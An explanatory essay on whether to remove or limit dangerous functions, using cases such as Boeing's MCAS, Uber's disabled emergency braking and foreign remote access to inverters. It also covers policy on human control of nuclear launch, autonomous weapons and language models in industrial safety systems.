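In November 2019, while regulators were reviewing Boeing's fixes, Jim Marko, an engineering manager at Canada's aviation regulator, Transport Canada, emailed colleagues in the United States, Europe and Brazil his view that MCAS "has to go" (Lampert and Shepardson, 2019). Transport Canada said the email was part of "working-level discussions" that it had not reviewed.

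paNOW's *Transport Canada official says software blamed for Boeing Max 8 crashes must* (2019) reports that Marko objected partly out of worry that, with so many issues still open, the final decisions would not rest on technical grounds. Marko accepted that removing MCAS would create certification problems but thought regulators could manage them, according to AVweb's *Canadian Official Suggests MCAS Be Scrapped On MAX*.

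Flight tests later gave this proposal some support. EASA found that the aircraft was stable without MCAS and had no tendency to pitch up. If the aircraft can fly safely without a function that contributed to 346 deaths, keeping that function seems odd.

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that set the conditions for the 737 MAX to fly again, explains why MCAS was kept when several members of the public wanted it removed. An aircraft in full working order must meet all the handling requirements, including the heavier control column, and the 737 MAX does so with MCAS. After a failure, an aircraft only has to be able to continue flying and land safely, which the 737 MAX can do without MCAS. The FAA compares this to a twin-engine aircraft, which must be able to land on one engine but is still built with two.

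Comparing MCAS to a second engine overstates its value a little, since a second engine does far more for safety. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says MCAS has only a limited effect on stability, though the aircraft needs that effect for full compliance. The added stability margin helps pilots during manoeuvres such as the approach to a stall. Pilots would lose that margin on every flight if MCAS were removed, but only after a failure if MCAS could switch itself off.

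Because the aircraft can do without MCAS, engineers could design it to switch off whenever its data were in doubt. The new software compares two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and a British pilots' union were among those who wanted three or more readings, so that two good ones could override a bad one. The FAA replied that this was unnecessary because losing MCAS is safe. If MCAS had been essential, two sensors would not have been enough, since comparing two conflicting readings does not reveal which is right.

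The rule also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high, and caps the movement so that pilots can overcome it with the control column alone. If both sensors failed in the same way at the same time, which the FAA considers very unlikely, MCAS would activate once and the pilots could still control the aircraft.

Removing MCAS would not have eliminated every cause of the same harm. EASA widened its investigation to everything that could push the nose down by mistake, and found that a fault in a bundle of wires could also make the stabiliser move uncontrollably. Regulators therefore required Boeing to separate the wires.

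Limiting MCAS seems reasonable, because the caps greatly reduce what it can do while keeping a small benefit near a stall, where pilots need it. The argument for removal was stronger in November 2019, when Marko could not yet know whether the limits would work. The FAA's rule took effect in November 2020. Canada let the aircraft return to service on 20 January 2021, according to evidence given to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada, and EASA followed a week later. EASA also got Boeing to agree to improve the angle-of-attack system further, first on a later model and then on aircraft already in service.

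### Emergency braking on Uber's test car

Sometimes taking a function out is a mistake. The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were off while Uber's own driving system was in control. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had not replaced their full capabilities.

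Uber's system could brake to avoid a collision, but not to make an unavoidable one less severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* describes the feature behind this limit, called "action suppression". When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it alerted the person behind the wheel. Uber's engineers added the delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, which is a sensible aim because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it.

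In Tempe, the system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Suppose the car was moving at 18 metres a second (about 40 miles an hour), its brakes took half a second to act, and they then slowed it by 7 metres a second every second. It would have travelled 9 metres before slowing, with 12.6 metres left. Its speed at impact would have been

√(18² − 2 × 7 × 12.6) ≈ 12 metres a second

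or about 27 miles an hour, with less than half its original energy. The car actually hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Nobody can say whether the slower impact would have been survivable, but the delay gave up most of the chance to find out.

The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it also called this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings that could reveal inattentive operators.

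Uber could have dealt with false alarms better by allowing gentler braking during the one-second delay or by lowering the car's test speed. A lower speed would have limited the dangerous function (driving) without limiting the protective one (braking). After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

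The braking decision was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed Uber's risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

### Remote access to electric buses

The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter tested remote access to electric buses in 2025. Whoever can change the software on every bus might be able to stop them all, a concern similar to the one about disconnecting electricity meters remotely. Cutting the connection would prevent that but would also end useful services such as remote updates and fault diagnosis.

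These services do not all need the same access. A bus can report a fault over a link that only sends data, so an operator could keep diagnosis and block incoming commands. Updates do need a way in, but a technician could install them at the depot, a few buses at a time. If a hypothetical operator with 1,000 buses updated 20 a night, a bad update that stopped the buses the next morning would affect 2% of the fleet. But at that rate, an urgent security fix would take 50 nights to reach every bus.

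Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often urgent fixes are needed and whether the one-way link is really one-way.

### Recurring errors and their warning signs

These cases cannot show how often limits fail, or whether removing a function is generally better than limiting it. Most are well documented because something went wrong or a regulator stepped in. If companies limited 1,000 functions and 990 never caused trouble, investigation reports would cover the other ten. When designers drop a function before release, there is no recall notice. The two withdrawals were also unusually easy, because the functions had little value by then. Hindsight also makes a few worried emails at Boeing stand out from thousands of routine ones. But the cases do show that certain mistakes happen, and that some were visible beforehand.

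**A function's authority can grow after the hazard analysis.** MCAS is the clearest example. The warning sign is a change to a function's force, speed, range or trigger without a matching revision of the safety assessment. It is especially worrying if staff also discuss how to describe the change so that it attracts less scrutiny. Software updates make such changes easier. Tesla's rolling stops, for example, reached cars already on the road, some built in 2016. Whenever developers increase what a function can do, they should therefore re-estimate the worst damage it could cause, including by acting repeatedly.

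**A protective function becomes optional.** Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests. The FAA says Boeing meant an alert that tells 737 MAX pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree to be standard, but accidentally linked it to an optional display, so it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen the display. Designers can look for protection that depends on a purchase option, a comfort setting or a test mode, then ask what would happen without it. They should ask the same question before removing a function, because one that looks dangerous when it misfires may be preventing a worse accident.

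**The job of preventing harm shifts to a person.** Uber relied on an operator with little to do, Boeing on pilots reacting within seconds, and Medtronic on wearers noticing an alert. A safety argument that depends on a human reaction needs evidence from people in realistic conditions. EASA found that the crews in the two 737 MAX crashes faced several alerts at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Average reaction times can also mislead, since Boeing's typical figure of four seconds was of little use to a crew that took ten.

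**The companies acted only after harm or outside involvement.** Boeing, Cruise and Uber acted after people had been killed or injured. Tesla and Medtronic acted without any known injuries, but only after a regulator became involved at Tesla and a security researcher at Medtronic. Inside a company, the warning sign is that someone answers a question about the worst case with reassurance instead of a test, as happened when Boeing's staff asked about faulty sensors.

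A deadline for deciding whether to keep a function can help when the danger is known but nobody has yet been hurt. The team records the date and what evidence would justify keeping the function. Medtronic's understanding of the replay attack did not change between 2018 and 2021, so a deadline might have brought the withdrawal forward by up to three years.

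## Functions that governments and whole industries rule out

Medtronic could withdraw its remote controllers on its own, because wearers who stopped using them were safer whatever other pump makers did. A country that gives up a weapon gains much less safety, because its rivals can still use the same weapon against it.

Rivals can each have reason to build a weapon that both would be better off without, as an example with invented scores shows. Two rival countries can each build drones that fire without waiting for a person's approval. If only one builds them, it gains 3 points and the other loses 3. Any country that builds them also loses 2 points, because the drones might attack the wrong target or start a war by accident. If both build them, the advantages cancel out and each scores –2. If neither does, each scores 0. But each country does better by building, whatever the other does, because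 it scores 1 instead of 0 if its rival holds back and –2 instead of –3 if its rival builds. So both build and score –2, when they could both have scored 0.

An agreement helps only if each side can catch the other cheating. Suppose the scores are yearly, the agreement runs for ten years, and a country that discovers cheating builds the drones at once. A country that cheats undetected for *y* years then scores a total of *y* − 2(10 − *y*), which is positive only if *y* is more than about 6.7. A country would therefore lose by cheating if inspections exposed the cheating within five years.

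Some decisions to leave out a dangerous function work without an agreement with others. A chemical plant that keeps language models out of its safety system protects its own workers even if every competitor uses them in theirs, although the competitors may save some money.

### Nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

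Congress put a related principle into law the following month in its *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. A Senate committee went further in June 2026 with a draft that would ban AI from the launch decision outright, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The UN General Assembly adopted its own resolution in December 2025.

| Text | What it rules out | Who is bound | What it still allows | Means of checking |
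|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | A decision to use nuclear weapons without human control | Both governments, politically but not legally | AI in warning, planning and targeting | None |
| Section 1638, 2024 | AI that compromises nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions | The US government, as a statement of policy | AI that helps with planning or secures communications and early-warning networks | No inspections or penalties |
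| Senate committee draft, 2026 | AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | The US military, if the draft becomes law | AI in nuclear targeting | Oversight by Congress |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems without human control and oversight | Nobody legally | AI inside those systems, under human oversight | No inspections |

The Senate draft is part of the yearly defence bill, which has stalled. A Senate vote to open debate failed on 14 July 2026, and the House passed its own version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had to agree on a final text in mid-November.

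At the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 44 abstained and nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. American diplomats objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US had already accepted human control in its own law and in the statement with China, so it probably objects more to outsiders setting the rule than to the rule itself. In December 2026, 75 countries that support abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the demand for full human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according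 to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is an unusually easy function to leave out of an automated system. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike gains very little by letting a machine respond a few minutes sooner, and a mistake could kill millions. A government can therefore keep a promise not to automate the decision even if it doubts that its rival will do the same.

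All four texts require a human to make the decision, but most of them do little to govern what happens before it. Suppose an AI system reports that missiles are on their way and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president still decides, but perhaps with no other source of information, and human confirmation is a poor safeguard under those conditions. Section 1638 goes a little further, adding that AI should not compromise weapons systems or the checking of messages from commanders. Only the UN resolution demands human control and oversight of the command and communication systems as a whole, and the countries that own those systems did not vote for it.

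### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Armies already use such weapons on the battlefield, but as of August 2026 experts had not confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

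Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the development and use of the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles would presumably be restricted rather than prohibited, since it targets objects. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

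The safety case for such a treaty rests on how far a mistake can spread before someone stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three kinds of human control: a person must approve each attack, a person supervises and can intervene, or a person cannot intervene in time. Scharre defines "damage potential" as the harm a system could do before a person can correct it, so unlike under the definition used for the meters, it depends on the kind of control.

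Suppose a weapon carries 20 missiles, fires one every 30 seconds, and has a fault that makes it mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones. Suppose also that an operator who approves each shot realises the mistake after the first hit, and that a supervisor takes two minutes to notice and stop the weapon. The table is based on these assumptions, and all the figures are invented.

| Human control | Missiles fired wrongly by one weapon | By 100 weapons with the same fault |
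|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | 1 | 100 |
| Supervises and can stop it | 4 | 400 |
| Cannot intervene in time | 20 | 2,000 |

Scharre thinks many weapons of the same type could fail together because of hacking, a software error or an enemy who has learned how to fool them. Better design and testing make this less likely but cannot rule it out. But the risk may be manageable for very simple weapons in limited, controlled settings. Scharre also thought that militaries could probably use some autonomous weapons lawfully even in 2016, for example against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians are present.

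The military case against a ban rests mainly on the need for speed and the capabilities of rivals. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in May 2026 that a planned American interceptor in space would ideally hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve the shot. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael also said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can now do. The Pentagon has asked Congress to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year.

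### What Geneva decided

Countries discussed the ICRC's proposal in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

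The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate. For now, the decision does not rule out any function, is not binding and includes no way to check compliance.

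Amnesty International and other campaigners had urged the conference to start treaty negotiations with a one-year limit. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate largely to countries that used the consensus rule to block progress. The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. But Russia never joined that ban, and several European countries have recently left it over Russian threats, as ThePrint notes. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably face the same strain.

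Compliance would be harder to check than it is for landmines. An inspector can find a mine, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting. A country could keep the approval step during inspections and remove it with an update when war breaks out. The drone's ability to act without approval would be disabled rather than absent, in the terms used for the off-switch.

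### Language models in industrial plants

Power stations, waterworks and factories use "operational technology", the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and Britain, published joint guidance on using AI there, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency.)

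The agencies conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can give operators plausible but false information. They mean physical safety, so the advice would cover decisions such as whether to shut down an overheating boiler.

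The excluded function is quite narrow. A language model may still help plan maintenance or improve business processes, typically using data exported from the plant's own network. Simpler predictive models can work closer to the machinery, for instance to detect a pump that is wearing out. The advice is also compatible with automation in general, and a conventional safety controller with fixed logic can still shut down a boiler without human approval.

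Other parts of the guidance limit functions rather than exclude them. Plant owners should restrict AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They should decide in advance how poorly an AI system must perform before the plant returns to conventional systems. They should also send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant. This last measure is the easiest to check, because an engineer can look for a permanent connection.

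The guidance is voluntary, and owners check their own compliance through logs, audits and tests. Its main effect may come through purchasing, because the agencies advise owners to demand that suppliers disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off. A supplier may refuse a small waterworks that asks for this alone, but it has a good reason to agree if buyers in seven countries make the same request.

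### Foreign remote control of solar and battery plants

Solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers often keep a remote connection to them for updates and fault diagnosis. Anyone who controls that connection might be able to switch off many plants at once.

Under a law that Lithuania's parliament passed in November 2024, suppliers from countries that Lithuania regards as security threats, including China, may not have remote access to the control systems of solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. The ban covers only these suppliers, so owners can still operate their own plants remotely.

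Lithuania could act alone because the law protects its own power supply even if other countries do nothing. The protection is only partial because countries on a connected grid share the same frequency, so a sudden loss of power in one affects its neighbours.

The 100-kilowatt limit also misses small systems that are dangerous when switched off together. If 250,000 homes each have a 10-kilowatt solar system running at full output, switching them all off removes 2.5 gigawatts of supply, as much power as the 5 million homes in the meter example were using. Basing the limit on the total capacity that one supplier can reach would fit the danger better.

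An inspector can check a plant by looking for any route from its controls to the manufacturer's servers. This check would miss a mobile modem hidden inside an inverter, unless someone opened the device or watched for radio signals.

The European Commission proposed a broader approach in January 2026. Its revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers high-risk in critical sectors such as energy. A rule about suppliers is simpler to enforce than one about remote control, because it is easy to check who made a device. But it could exclude harmless equipment with no remote connection, and it would not help if an attacker took over the servers of a trusted European manufacturer.

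### Objections to ruling functions out

A ban can outlast the technical reasons for it. The advice on language models in industrial plants is based largely on their unreliability, but they have improved much since December 2025. A permanent rule might one day exclude a model that makes better safety decisions than the controllers it would replace.

A safety decision needs evidence about rare failures, which good average performance does not provide. Developers also usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same readings could produce different decisions, which makes the evidence harder to collect. The agencies' phrase "almost certainly" allows them to revise their position later. A law can also allow for revision by setting a review date and listing the evidence that would justify lifting the ban.

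Some bans also have reasons that better technology would not remove. The UN and the Red Cross call the autonomous targeting of people "a moral red line", as Al-Monitor reports, and a more accurate weapon would still cross it. Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn warns that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any rules exist. A parliament can repeal a ban with one vote, but delaying a ban can be harder to reverse because an army that has built its plans around a weapon will resist giving it up.

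Definitions are a more serious weakness. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. The ICRC's definition covers weapons that both select targets and apply force. A drone that picks its own targets but waits for a person to press a button before firing is autonomous under the bill but not under the ICRC's definition. A manufacturer could escape a ban that used the ICRC's wording by adding the button, even if an operator had to approve a target every 36 seconds.

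Diplomats in Geneva have tried to prevent this by requiring "context appropriate human judgment and control". That requirement addresses the right problem, but it is vague. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" for years without clearly defining them. The Senate committee's draft is more useful because it lists what a system must provide, including a way to stop it, monitoring data for its operators, and records of how it selected targets. If those records also showed how long each approval took, an investigator could tell whether the operator had really made a decision.

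Ruling out a function can also cause harm if people would do the job worse than the machine. Scharre acknowledges that soldiers kill civilians and their own side by mistake, and sometimes commit atrocities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was therefore premature. If Arkin is right, a ban would lead to more deaths, just as delaying safer cars would.

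Scharre replies that a tired soldier's mistake is limited to that soldier, while a software fault can recur in every weapon of the same type. A lower average error rate could therefore come with a much larger worst case. Scharre also recommends combining people and machines wherever possible, with machines providing speed and precision and people providing judgement. A ban could allow this by prohibiting machines only from starting attacks. A machine that cancels a strike when it detects a school bus would remain legal, and its false alarms would cause missed targets rather than deaths.

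### Bans compared with performance standards

A ban excludes a function no matter how well it is built, while a performance standard accepts any design that achieves a required result. American policy on autonomous weapons is closer to a standard, except for nuclear launch. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the bill behind the Senate draft, would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

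A standard allows better technology without a new law and gives manufacturers a reason to improve. It also avoids some arguments over definitions, because a weapon that kills the wrong people fails the standard whether or not it counts as autonomous.

The result is difficult to measure. Suppose a standard allows one wrong attack in 1,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error to show that a system meets it, and an enemy will look for conditions that the trials did not cover. The Senate draft requires systems to work "against adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test this.

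If nobody can show that a function meets the required failure rate, a strict standard has the same effect as a ban. A lenient standard allows the function to be approved on weak evidence, which is worse than having no standard if buyers take the approval as proof of safety.

Someone also has to set the threshold for acceptable risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is partly a moral judgement, which a company's safety team or managers should not make alone. In mature industries, engineers can often look up the threshold in a standard that legislators have approved, but no such standard exists yet for the most advanced AI.

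A threshold is also easier to weaken than a ban. Officials under pressure from a rival can raise the permitted error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 500, then to one in 200, and each step looks small. Breaking a ban is a single step that other countries, courts and journalists are more likely to notice, provided they can see it at all.

A ban therefore makes most sense when one failure would be catastrophic, the function adds little, and outsiders can check that it is absent. Automated nuclear launch meets the first two conditions but not the third. Remote access to large solar plants comes closer to meeting all three. A standard works better when failures are small and frequent enough to count. CISA's guidance includes a fictional example in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the worst result it lists for an error is replacing equipment too early. The owner can judge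 the system by whether it cuts downtime by the targeted 25%.
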